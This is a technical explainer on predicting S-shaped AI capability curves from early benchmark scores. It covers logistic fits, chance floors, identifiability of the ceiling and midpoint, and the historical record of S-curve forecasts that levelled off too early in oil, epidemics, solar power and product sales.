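# Predicting S-shaped AI capability curves before their inflection point

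## What is an S-shaped capability curve, and what would it mean to predict one early?

An S-shaped capability curve is a graph of how well AI systems perform a task, plotted against the resources used to train them. Small systems score no better than guessing, larger ones improve quickly, and the largest all score close to the maximum. The shape is also called an S-curve or sigmoid. A much-cited example is modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Kearns (2026) recalls in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that smaller language models seemed incapable of it, and that accuracy suddenly began to rise once training passed about 10^22 arithmetic operations.

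The vertical axis normally shows the share of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The horizontal axis usually shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate for language models, used in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), is six times the number of parameters (adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. Since models differ in compute by many powers of ten, researchers plot its logarithm, log-compute. In base 10, one unit of log-compute is a tenfold increase in compute, and the model in this example is at 22.8. Researchers can also use other covariates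 (variables used to predict the score). Kearns, for example, uses the logarithm of parameter count alone.

Developers want to predict the curve before it rises because they must commit money and plan safety tests before a large training run has produced anything to test. Policymakers want early predictions because rules such as Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act single out models with "high impact capabilities", and the public may be using an unforeseen capability before anyone has assessed it.

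### The logistic curve

The commonest formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

score = L / (1 + exp(-k(x - x0)))

Here x is log-compute, and L, k and x0 are unknown. L is the ceiling, the level towards which the curve flattens. The steepness k sets how abruptly the score rises. The midpoint x0 is the log-compute at which the score is halfway to the ceiling. On a logistic curve, this is also the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten.

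This version starts from zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests. A model that picks at random among four options scores 25%, and that chance floor, c, has to go into the formula:

score = c + (L - c) / (1 + exp(-k(x - x0)))

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) fits a curve of this kind against the logarithm of the number of training examples, with the floor fixed at 25% and the other three values free. The floor is normally known in advance because it depends on the number of answer options. In the 19 tasks that Kearns took from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, the number of options ranged from 2 to 19, so the expected score from guessing ranged from 50% to about 5%.

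The table shows an invented case with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 23.

| Training compute | Log-compute | Score | Rescaled score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20 | 25.2% | 0.002 | -6 |
| 10^21 | 21 | 26.3% | 0.018 | -4 |
| 10^22 | 22 | 33.3% | 0.119 | -2 |
| 10^23 | 23 | 60.0% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 86.7% | 0.881 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 25 | 93.7% | 0.982 | 4 |
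| 10^26 | 26 | 94.8% | 0.998 | 6 |

The score rises 8 points as compute grows from 10^20 to 10^22 operations, and 53 points over the next hundredfold increase. At the midpoint, the slope is k(L - c)/4, which here is 35 points per tenfold increase in compute.

### Rescaling and the logit

The last two columns of the table put the score into forms that allow comparison across tests. Rescaling sets guessing to 0 and the best attainable score to 1:

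rescaled score = (score - c) / (L - c)

The best attainable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. The research organisation Epoch AI corrects for this before it combines dozens of benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for the three easier tiers. If a perfect model could have earned at most 57% on those tiers, a raw score of 30% becomes 30/57, or 0.53.

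The logit of a rescaled score p is log(p / (1 - p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. It turns a logistic curve into a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the midpoint, so the logits in the table rise by exactly 2 per row. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), on predicting missing benchmark scores from known ones, includes the logit among its candidate transformations because taking logits spreads apart scores near 0 and 100.

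That spreading also magnifies noise at the low end. If the 26.3% in the second row were one percentage point lower, which could easily happen by chance over a few hundred guesses, the logit would drop from -4 to -5.6. A model that scored 24.9% by bad luck would have no logit, because its rescaled score would be negative. The calculation also requires the ceiling, which a forecaster may not know.

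### Why a finite test gives an S

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model answers each one correctly once the model's log-compute passes that question's threshold. Ten thresholds lie between 21 and 22, forty between 22 and 23, forty between 23 and 24, and ten between 24 and 25. Ignoring guessing, the scores at 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 are 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100. These scores form an S-curve because most of the questions are of middling difficulty, not because anything about the models sped up in the middle.

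*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score as a model's chance of success at each level of difficulty, averaged over the difficulties of the benchmark's questions. On a single question, a model's chance of success rises gradually with ability. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school examinations, treats this chance as a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. The steepness of the whole curve therefore depends on both how gradual the rise is on each question and how much the questions vary in difficulty. Kearns treats all questions in a task as equally hard, and so can apply the single-question formula to the whole task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) lets difficulty vary within a benchmark. It treats the score as a logistic function of a model's capability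 minus the benchmark's difficulty, with a curve that is less steep when the questions vary more in difficulty.

Real benchmarks don't always spread their questions across difficulty as evenly as a logistic curve implies. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks and placed each benchmark's questions on a scale from 0 to 1. In 10 of the 25, spreading the questions evenly would require moving them by an average of at least 0.10. Many benchmarks also had wide gaps with no questions in them. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap can leave the score unchanged, however often one repeats the test. A capability curve may therefore be flat because the test lacks questions at the difficulty where the model is improving.

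Averaging over many tasks smooths such irregularities. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed group let five AI models work for 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks in areas such as software and mathematics. The horizontal axis was working time, and the models received no further training. Progress on single tasks was erratic, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and reversals, but the average over all tasks closely followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation for every model. This somewhat overstates how well the curve fits, because the quantity averaged was the best score so far, which cannot fall. A comparison with other formulas is more informative. The logistic missed by 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, three other S-shaped formulas missed by 0.398 to 0.404, and a straight line missed by 0.717. Even long stretches of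 data can therefore support an S-shaped curve without showing which S-shaped formula is correct.

The choice of formula matters because S-curves need not be symmetrical. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive an asymmetrical one without assuming that tasks vary in difficulty. They assume that an answer counts only if the model gets all T of its tokens right, that each token is an independent draw, and that reducible loss (the part of a model's prediction error on text that more training could still remove) falls as a power of compute C. The chance of a perfect answer is then exp(-A T C^(-a)), with A and a constant. Plotted against log-compute, this is a Gompertz curve, which has its inflection point at 37% of its ceiling instead of at half. A logistic has its inflection point at the halfway mark, so fitting one to such data will put one of those two points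 in the wrong place.

### Compute and the calendar

Many published graphs plot scores against release date instead of compute. Ho and colleagues note that both versions look roughly S-shaped. For models built with the same recipe, a curve over compute shows how scores change as compute increases. A curve over time also depends on how fast developers increase compute and how fast better methods reduce the compute they need.

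Training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, according to Kearns's plot of Epoch AI's data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. In the invented table, going from 26% to 94% takes four more units of log-compute. Growth in compute alone would cover that in almost five years. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency as well, it would take two and a half years, and with a fiftyfold gain, a little over a year and a half.

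A score can level off over time because developers have stopped increasing their spending, even if the score is still far below its ceiling. A new training method can also restart improvement over time after it seemed to have leveled off. Neither event necessarily indicates where the inflection point lies on the compute axis.

### Four things to predict

"Predicting the curve" can mean at least four things. Suppose the table shows the true curve, and a forecaster has results only for models up to 10^22 operations, the best of which scores 33%.

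The easiest thing to predict is the next model's score. With twice the compute, that model will score 39%, and a forecast that repeats the last result will miss by less than 6 points. With ten times the compute, it will score 60%, and the same forecast will miss by 27 points. How impressive an accurate forecast is depends on how much the compute increased and how much the score changed.

A regulator or a safety team is more likely to ask at what compute the score crosses some threshold. Turning the logistic formula around gives the answer for a target score s:

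x = x0 + (1/k) log((s - c) / (L - s))

where log is the natural logarithm. For a target of 80% the table's curve gives 4.5 × 10^23 operations. Had the ceiling been 100%, with everything else the same, it would have been 3.2 × 10^23, and with a ceiling of 78% no amount of compute would do. Errors here are multiples of compute, so a miss of half a unit on the log scale means a training run about three times larger or smaller than expected. A different threshold, the point where the rise begins, also appears in the literature. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* locates it by hand, at the log-compute where accuracy improves sharply, a procedure that needs a graph on which the rise is already visible.

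The midpoint is even harder to estimate, partly because it lies halfway to a ceiling that the forecaster may not know. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) also argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain much information about initial growth but very little about what comes after. Ho and colleagues had this problem with the newest and hardest benchmarks in their collection. Few models had done well on them, and most scores lay on the flat early part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that this made their estimates of difficulty, which are the midpoints in their model, too high.

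The ceiling can be the easiest of the four to predict or the hardest. On a test with a sound answer key it is 100%, but elsewhere forecasters have to estimate it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), on training by trial and reward, describes fitting the ceiling, midpoint and steepness together as challenging. It instead tries a grid of ceilings and midpoints and fits the steepness for each pair. Its fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way on a scale from 0 to 1, and it suggests a margin of error of 0.02. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-curve to results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They take 80% as the maximum because no model in their dataset had scored higher, so a better model could show that the ceiling is too low.

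Even a correct ceiling is a limit on the test score and may not limit the underlying ability. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each interval, so the measure is accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to finish the longest task it can with tolerable reliability, and task length has no upper bound. The same series of models could level off on the first measure while still improving on the second.

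## Why do data from before the inflection point say so little about the rest?

A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential curve, which has neither a ceiling nor an inflection point. Scores from that stretch therefore show how fast the curve is rising but very little about where it will level off.

### The early tail

Take the logistic formula with a chance floor of zero, and write A for L exp(-k x0). The formula becomes

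score = A exp(kx) / (1 + A exp(kx)/L)

While the score is small compared with the ceiling L, this is very close to

score ≈ A exp(kx) × (1 - A exp(kx)/L)

The first part, A exp(kx), is exponential growth. The ceiling appears only in the correction factor in brackets, which lowers the score by about 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling and by about 10% when it is at 10%. Early scores can therefore determine k and A, but they do not separate the ceiling from the midpoint, because A combines the two. The midpoint is log(L/A)/k, so a curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint 0.69/k further to the right has the same A and almost the same early tail.

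The table compares two such curves. Both have a steepness of 1 and an A of 1, but one has a ceiling of 1 and the other a ceiling of 2.

| Units from the first curve's midpoint | Score, ceiling 1 | Score, ceiling 2 | Gap, relative to the first curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.0180 | 0.0181 | 0.9% |
| -2 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.574 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.929 | 96% |

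If the steepness were 2 per tenfold increase in compute, two of these units would equal one tenfold increase. A forecaster one tenfold increase before the first curve's midpoint would have to distinguish 0.119 from 0.127.

Suppose these are shares of questions answered correctly. The standard error of a share p measured on n questions is the square root of p(1 - p)/n. At the later point, the test needs a little over 7,000 questions for the gap to equal two standard errors, even if the forecaster knows k and A exactly and has only these two ceilings to choose between. Two units earlier, it needs about 2.7 million. A share can't have a ceiling of 2, but halving both curves gives possible ceilings of 50% and 100%. The test then needs about 16,000 questions at the later point, because halving the scores shrinks the gap more than it shrinks the standard error.

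In this comparison the forecaster knew the steepness. If the steepness is also unknown, an exponential with no ceiling can closely match a logistic curve up to the midpoint. *estimating logistic curves* gives the example of 0.51 exp(0.69x), which stays within about 0.018 of a logistic with ceiling 1 and steepness 1 everywhere below the midpoint. The essay then calculates how many noisy observations an analyst needs to tell a logistic from the exponential closest to it. The analyst starts by considering the two curves equally likely and succeeds when the probability they still give the exponential is, on average, less than 1 in 16.

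With a standard error of 0.05, typical of a score near 25% on a 75-question test, the analyst needs at least 14 observations if the data extend to the midpoint. The minimum rises to 38 if the data stop at a third of the ceiling and to 69 if they stop at a quarter, and few developers train 69 models of one family. Even these minimums are probably far too low. Averaging away ten times as much noise ordinarily takes a hundred times as many observations, but when the standard error rises from 0.005 to 0.05, the essay's minimum for data up to a quarter of the ceiling rises only from 6 to 69. The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent and fall where the two curves differ most.

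### How much information an early score carries

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of observations can pin down an unknown number. For the ceiling alone, with A and k already known, it is

I(L) = sum over models of (∂y/∂L)² / σ²

Here y is a model's expected score, ∂y/∂L is the change in that score per unit change in the ceiling, and σ is the standard error of the measured score. An estimate of L that is right on average can't have a variance below 1/I(L). For the logistic curve, ∂y/∂L works out as (y/L)², so the information in one score is

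(y/L)⁴ / σ²

Data from before the inflection point provide little information about the ceiling, mostly because the information from each model's score is proportional to the fourth power of that score. With equal standard errors, a model scoring at 10% of the ceiling provides 1/625 as much information about the ceiling as a model scoring at 50%.

With several unknowns, the Fisher information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each. The inverse of this matrix sets a lower limit on the variances of the estimates (Browning and Simpson, 2022, *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*). If the matrix has no inverse, the variance of at least one estimate is infinite. Early data bring the matrix close to having no inverse because, over a short stretch of the tail, slightly raising the ceiling changes the curve in nearly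 the same way as slightly raising the steepness, so an error in one can hide an error in the other.

In an invented example, four models lie 5, 4, 3 and 2 units before the midpoint of a logistic with ceiling 1 and steepness 1. Each answers 1,000 open-ended questions, so lucky guesses don't raise the scores. If the forecaster already knows k and A, the smallest possible standard error for the ceiling is 0.70. If the forecaster has to estimate k and A from the same four scores, that minimum rises to 4.9, nearly five times the ceiling.

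Early data can be informative about some parameters of a logistic curve while leaving its ceiling very uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits logistic growth curves to simulated observations from different parts of the curve. Observations from the early and middle parts gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting value than the same number spread over the whole curve. But when the unknowns were the growth rate and the ceiling, those observations left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

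Even a large amount of data from before the inflection point may still leave the ceiling and midpoint uncertain. In a comment on the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a reader reports a simulation with 10,000 noisy points, all at least two units before the midpoint. The estimated steepness was between 0.91 and 1.01 with 90% probability, and the true value was 1. The ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined because a curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint could fit the same points. Fitting software often fails on such data because many very different curves fit almost equally well.

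This matters little to a forecaster who only wants to describe the early tail, where all of these curves agree. It matters more for a forecast of the ceiling or the midpoint, which extends beyond the data used for the fit. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review of the problem in systems biology, warns that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine such predictions.

### A lower bound with no upper bound

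A ceiling of 1 with a standard error of 4.9 would have a 95% range of roughly -9 to 11. Part of this range is impossible, because a rising score can't have a negative ceiling and the best of the four models has already reached 0.119. The error arises because Fisher information treats the fit as getting worse symmetrically, like a parabola, on either side of the best estimate. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) point out in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* that this assumption fails when the data can't identify a parameter, so they use the profile likelihood instead.

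The likelihood of a curve is the probability of the observed scores if that curve is the true one. To profile the ceiling, the forecaster fixes L at some value, finds the k and A that make the likelihood as high as possible, and records how far it falls short of the best fit overall. The forecaster then repeats this for other values of L. In symbols, with ℓ for the logarithm of the likelihood:

profile(L) = max over k and A of ℓ(L, k, A) - max over L, k and A of ℓ(L, k, A)

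An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every L whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. Unlike an interval built from a standard error, this one can be asymmetric or unbounded on one side.

With early data, the confidence interval for the ceiling usually has no upper limit. A ceiling below the scores already observed fits badly, because the curve would have to flatten where the scores are still rising. The profile therefore drops steeply on that side and gives a lower bound, usually close to the best score so far. As the ceiling rises, the curve approaches an exponential, so if an exponential also fits the data, they set no upper bound. In the example with four models, an exponential with a growth rate of 0.95 passes within about 0.1 percentage points of all four true scores, and raising the ceiling to infinity lowers the profile by only about 0.02. To rule out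 an infinite ceiling, the forecaster would need about 100,000 questions per model instead of 1,000.

Browning and Simpson found the same pattern in simulated tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells that grow in the laboratory until they reach a maximum size. They fitted a logistic curve to 22 measurements of the radius over 21 days, each with a standard error of 20 micrometres, and obtained both a lower and an upper bound on the maximum. When they instead used 22 measurements from the first five days, they could not obtain an upper bound, even with the standard error cut to 2 micrometres. They could infer only that the maximum had to exceed the sizes already observed.

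This lower bound has limited value for a safety team. It can show that a capability has not yet levelled off, but that is usually clear from the graph.

### When the slowdown leaves no trace

The obstacle discussed so far is noise. Without it, three points on a logistic curve would generally be enough to determine its ceiling, midpoint and steepness. Liu and colleagues call a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfectly accurate data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the noisy and limited data at hand do so. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable even from its early tail, but it is seldom practically identifiable from that tail. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* shows that ideal data also determine the final size of an epidemic in a more flexible version of the logistic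 model.

Some parameters can't be determined even from perfect data. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, cells divide and die at unknown rates, and exact counts of the population would determine only the difference between the two rates.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the ceiling can fail it too, once the forecaster stops assuming that the curve is logistic. They start from the equation for the slope:

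y' = k H(y) y

Here y is the height of the curve and H is a damping function, which slows growth as the curve rises. It is close to 1 while y is small and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case H = 1 - y/L, in which damping begins at once and grows in proportion to y. Nothing requires a real process to follow that rule. Another of their examples is

H = min(1, 2 - 2y/L)

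This function has no damping until the curve reaches half its ceiling, L. Up to that point growth is exactly exponential, and L does not enter the formula. After it, the curve follows the upper half of a logistic that is twice as steep. The slope is greatest at half the ceiling, so damping begins at the inflection point. Measurements from before the inflection point, however accurate, therefore show only that L is more than twice the values measured so far.

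With k = 1 and A = 1 again, the curves with ceilings of 1 and 2 are identical at every x below -0.69. They reach 0.80 and 1.00 at x = 0, and 0.97 and 1.76 at x = 1. A big enough test would have revealed the difference between ordinary logistic curves in advance, but no test, however big, would have done so here.

This formula is simplified, but late damping also occurs in models of real growth. A small spheroid grows exponentially while nutrients reach all its cells, and slows once they can no longer reach its centre. In the biological model that Browning and Simpson used to generate their data, the slowdown begins at a radius of 120 micrometres, and the final radius is about 320. They also fit a Gompertz curve with an upper limit on its growth rate, which is exponential up to 37% of the final radius and has its inflection point there. Something similar could happen on a benchmark if the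 harder half of the questions required a skill that the easier half did not, because steady progress on the easier half would give no sign of trouble with the harder half.

Using the wrong damping function distorts the estimated ceiling less when the data cover the whole curve. Browning and Simpson fitted a logistic curve to noise-free data from all 21 days and estimated a maximum radius of 316 micrometres, very near the true value. However, the fit overestimated the early growth rate by 21%, because a logistic curve has no period of undamped growth.

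The damping function can be estimated from the data, commonly with the Richards model, which replaces 1 - y/L with 1 - (y/L)^β, where β is one more unknown. At 10% of the ceiling, damping slows growth by 10% if β is 1 and by 0.01% if β is 4. The same change in β moves the inflection point from 50% of the ceiling to 67%. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) reports that fitting β along with the growth rate and the ceiling can leave β and the growth rate strongly dependent on each other, so that the data do not determine either. Researchers often avoid this by setting β to 1, which makes the estimates look more precise, but if the true β is different, the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

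Short-range forecasts are still possible if H does not jump, which is a reasonable assumption in practice. Without any restriction on H, past data wouldn't constrain even the next model's score. With this one, a model trained with slightly more compute will score close to the last one, where damping is much the same. But the ceiling lies at values of y that no model has reached, and continuity does little to constrain damping there. An early estimate of the ceiling therefore comes largely from the assumed form of the curve, and anyone who makes such an estimate needs a reason for that form that is independent of the fit.

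Where no such reason exists, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on S-curves and AI, suggests Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Forecasters who use this rule don't have to choose a damping function, but their answer depends on how they measure "long". If scores have improved exponentially from 10^18 to 10^22 operations, the rule gives another four tenfold steps when they measure in log-compute, but only one more doubling when they measure in operations.

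### When the ceiling is already known

*Think before you fit* lists three remedies for weakly identifiable parameters: measuring other outputs, refining the model and adding prior knowledge. The 100% limit on benchmark scores is valuable prior knowledge. Sandberg and colleagues treat a known ceiling as a separate case, which is much more favourable to the forecaster.

The midpoint of a logistic curve is log(L/A)/k. Early scores give A and k, so if the ceiling L is also known, they determine the midpoint, which is where the line of logits crosses zero. In the example with four models and 1,000 open-ended questions each, fixing the ceiling at 1 reduces the standard error of the midpoint to 0.25 units, even with the steepness still to be estimated. If the odds of a correct answer grow in proportion to compute, that error is a factor of about 1.3 in compute. Such a forecast would be useful when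 the best model scores 12%.

The estimate of the ceiling doesn't have to be exact either, since only its logarithm enters the formula. If a forecaster has the right A and k but assumes a ceiling of 100% when the true one is 90%, the estimated midpoint is off by 0.1 units. If the true ceiling is 57%, as it may have been for the easier tiers of the first FrontierMath, the midpoint is off by only 0.56 units, but any forecast of when the score will reach 80% is wrong because it never will.

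The form of the curve still has to be right. Suppose the early tail is exp(x) and the ceiling is 1. A logistic with that tail reaches 0.5 at x = 0. With Sandberg and colleagues' late damping, the curve reaches 0.5 at x = -0.69, which is half the compute if the odds grow in proportion to compute. This is the earliest possible answer if damping can only slow growth, because no curve can then reach a given score before the undamped exponential does. Extending the exponential therefore gives the earliest point at which the curve could reach a known threshold, but there is no similar limit on how late that point could be. Different link functions also give different lines through the same early scores, and their forecasts can differ by more than the 0.69 gap in this example.

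### What guessing costs

All of these examples used open-ended questions. On a multiple-choice test, much of the early tail disappears into the noise of guessing.

On a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, the score of a model that guesses every answer has a standard error of 1.37 percentage points. A score has to be about 2.74 points above the 25% floor to exceed it by two standard errors, and a smaller gain is hard to distinguish from luck. If scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, this threshold is 2.74/75, or about 3.7%.

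If the odds of success grow in proportion to compute, a model scoring 3.7% needs 26 times as much compute to reach the midpoint, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude. A forecaster predicting the inflection point from scores alone therefore has 1.4 orders of magnitude in which the rise is visible. If the odds grew only with the square root of compute, that range would double to 2.8 orders of magnitude.

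The smallest rescaled score that stands two standard errors clear of guessing is

2 × square root of (c / ((1 - c) n))

where c is the chance floor and n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, the results are as follows. The last row uses a slightly different rule, because without guessing the floor has no noise. It requires the score to be twice its own standard error, which takes about four correct answers.

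| Type of question | Chance floor | Smallest visible rescaled score | Tenfold steps before the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 6.3% | 1.2 |
| Four options | 25% | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| Ten options | 10% | 2.1% | 1.7 |
| Open-ended | 0% | 0.4% | 2.4 |

Replacing four-option questions with open-ended ones therefore lets the forecaster detect the rise at a tenth of the compute, if the open-ended questions are no harder. A longer multiple-choice test could also detect a tenth of the skill, but it would need a hundred times as many questions, or 100,000 instead of 1,000. An open-ended test would need only ten times as many.

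Even once a rise is visible, the forecaster still has to estimate the curve's steepness from several models before predicting the rest. If the four models from the earlier example each take 1,000 four-option questions, the standard error of the midpoint, with the ceiling known, rises from 0.25 units to 0.78, or from a factor of 1.3 in compute to a factor of 2.2. Only two of the four models are skilled enough to score clearly above chance.

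The two-standard-error rule also produces false alarms. A model that only guesses will pass it about once in 44 tries, so if a developer tests thirty such models, there is an even chance that at least one will appear to have started improving.

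## How far off have early S-curve forecasts been, and what knowledge improves them?

Forecasters have fitted S-curves to epidemics, oil production and the sales of new products for decades, and many of their forecasts have turned out wrong. Nearly all of these curves plot growth against time rather than training compute, but the fitting problem is the same. Most of the wrong forecasts leveled off too early and too low.

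### Fits to simulated curves

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used simulations to measure how far fitted curves miss a known true curve. They generated points along logistic curves, added random errors and fitted a new logistic to each set, making some 35,000 fits in all. By varying the size of the errors and the share of the curve that the points covered, they built look-up tables of the uncertainty in the ceiling, steepness and midpoint. Their rule of thumb is that if the points cover at least half of the curve's range and each is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, quotes the same result with 95% confidence.

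This rule covers forecasts made once the curve has reached its inflection point, because the lower half of a logistic ends there. It also leaves out the number of measurements. Suppose an analyst measures a logistic with a steepness of 1 at five evenly spaced places, from four units before the midpoint to the midpoint, with a random error of 10% of each reading. The Fisher information implies that the estimated ceiling has a standard error of at least 39%. To estimate the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence, the analyst needs ten or eleven measurements at each place, or more than 50 in all.

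Fits to less of the curve are less accurate. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) reproduces a chart from the earlier study showing fits to only the first 20% of a curve. On that chart, a steepness estimate 10% lower can go with a ceiling twice as high. Debecker and Modis concede that a forecast becomes less interesting as more data make it more accurate.

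How long a forecaster has to wait depends on the kind of data. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, derive a minimum for two standard models. One is the SIR model of epidemics, which sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The other is the Bass model of product sales, in which some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers:

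dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 - F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, p measures initiative, and q measures imitation. When imitation dominates, F follows a nearly logistic curve with steepness q.

Let N be the eventual number of buyers or infections and m the number observed so far. Baek and colleagues prove that any estimate of N that is right on average has an expected squared error, relative to N², of at least the order of N²/m³. The forecaster therefore needs about N^(2/3) observations before the error falls below N. For a product that will eventually have a million buyers, that is about 10,000 sales, or 1% of the market, give or take a constant factor. But early growth is exponential, and at that rate growing from one buyer to N^(2/3) takes two-thirds as long as growing from one to N. They therefore conclude that nobody can predict the total until at least two-thirds of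 the time to the peak in sales has passed. Even this assumes that the forecaster sees every purchase, has the right model and already knows the rate of imitation.

### Why fitted curves bend too soon

Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak person by person and refitted a logistic to the running total of cases as new data arrived. The true inflection point came at about time 20. Until then, the fits kept placing the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fitted ceiling tended towards twice the current number of cases.

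These errors arise because a logistic curve at height y grows more slowly than an exponential by the fraction y/L, where L is the ceiling. Early data therefore give an estimate of 1/L, which the forecaster has to invert to get L. Suppose the current level is 1, the true ceiling is 20, and noise gives the estimate of 1/L a standard error of 0.3. The true value of 1/L is 0.05, one-sixth of that error. In about 43% of fits the estimate is negative, so growth appears faster than exponential and the fitted curve has no ceiling. In another 43% the estimate is above 0.1, which puts the ceiling below 10. The remaining 13% of fits put the ceiling above 10.

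A forecaster who discards the fits without a ceiling will therefore see mostly low ceilings. In this example, the median ceiling among the remaining fits is 4.5 times the current level, and doubling the noise lowers it to 2.4 times. It can't fall much further because a ceiling below the current level would contradict the data.

Sandberg and colleagues add that, with no other information, a reasonable guess for the ceiling is twice the current level. If the ceiling follows a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for a quantity of unknown scale, its median can be twice the level already reached. But they regularly saw true ceilings far above that. An S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so a forecaster is unlikely to see it when it is halfway to its ceiling.

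Marketing researchers had found a similar pattern in real sales. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, report that the fitted ceiling of a Bass model is often close to the number of buyers already counted. As more data come in, the estimated rate of imitation tends to fall, and lower rates of imitation go with higher ceilings. Modis says that every program for fitting logistic curves tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as the constraints allow, and that noisy data make this worse.

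### Oil, epidemics, solar power and product sales

The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, though shale drilling has since taken it past that level. Later forecasters of the world peak often fitted Hubbert's bell-shaped curve, which is the slope of an S-curve of cumulative production. Sandberg and colleagues collected published dates for the world peak and found that forecasters kept predicting it was near while production kept growing. Not all of those predictions came from fitted curves. Still, oil should be a favourable case for curve fitting, because production records are long and the amount in the ground is finite.

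COVID-19 forecasts were further off within months. Sandberg and colleagues recount a July 2020 forecast by Wang and colleagues, who combined a logistic model with machine learning. They predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October 2020 and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Logistic curves had fitted Chinese outbreaks well after the fact, when data from the upper half of the curve were available. This may have made the method look more reliable than it was.

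*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the solar power projections in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which repeatedly showed installations levelling off, though they kept growing at the same rate. It also cites United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off while the fall continued. Its top example is a 2026 S-curve fit to data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The energy agency's projections are scenarios built on assumptions about policy and cost, so they are evidence of a habit among forecasters more than of a fault in curve fitting.

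Actual fits to solar data have also gone wrong. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) fitted diffusion curves to national figures. One fit gave a market potential of about 3 gigawatts, almost the same as the last observation and 50% below the minimum target. The paper dismisses this estimate as trivial because growth had not yet slowed enough to reveal a ceiling. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early household installations and predicted later quarters with an average error of 47%. Its estimates, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046, put the peak in new installations about 96 quarters, or 24 years, after the start, so an early fit can fail even when it doesn't place the peak near the present, as such fits usually do.

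S-curve forecasting has been studied longest for product sales, and the results are discouraging. Baek and colleagues cite studies from the late 1990s in which estimates of the eventual number of buyers still varied dramatically halfway through the process. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), which uses a Bass model to simulate the adoption of new technology, warns that every estimation method is unreliable when there are few observations. Choosing the right kind of S-curve is just as hard. Meade and Islam (1998), quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, simulated data from known processes and found that how well a curve fit the data was an inadequate guide to which process had produced them.

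### When the world changes after the forecast

Some of these forecasts might have failed even if nothing had changed. The rules in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated outbreak stayed the same throughout, so the error came only from the fitting. In real cases, a new policy or technology can also shift the curve after the forecast, and it is often hard to tell how much of the error each cause explains.

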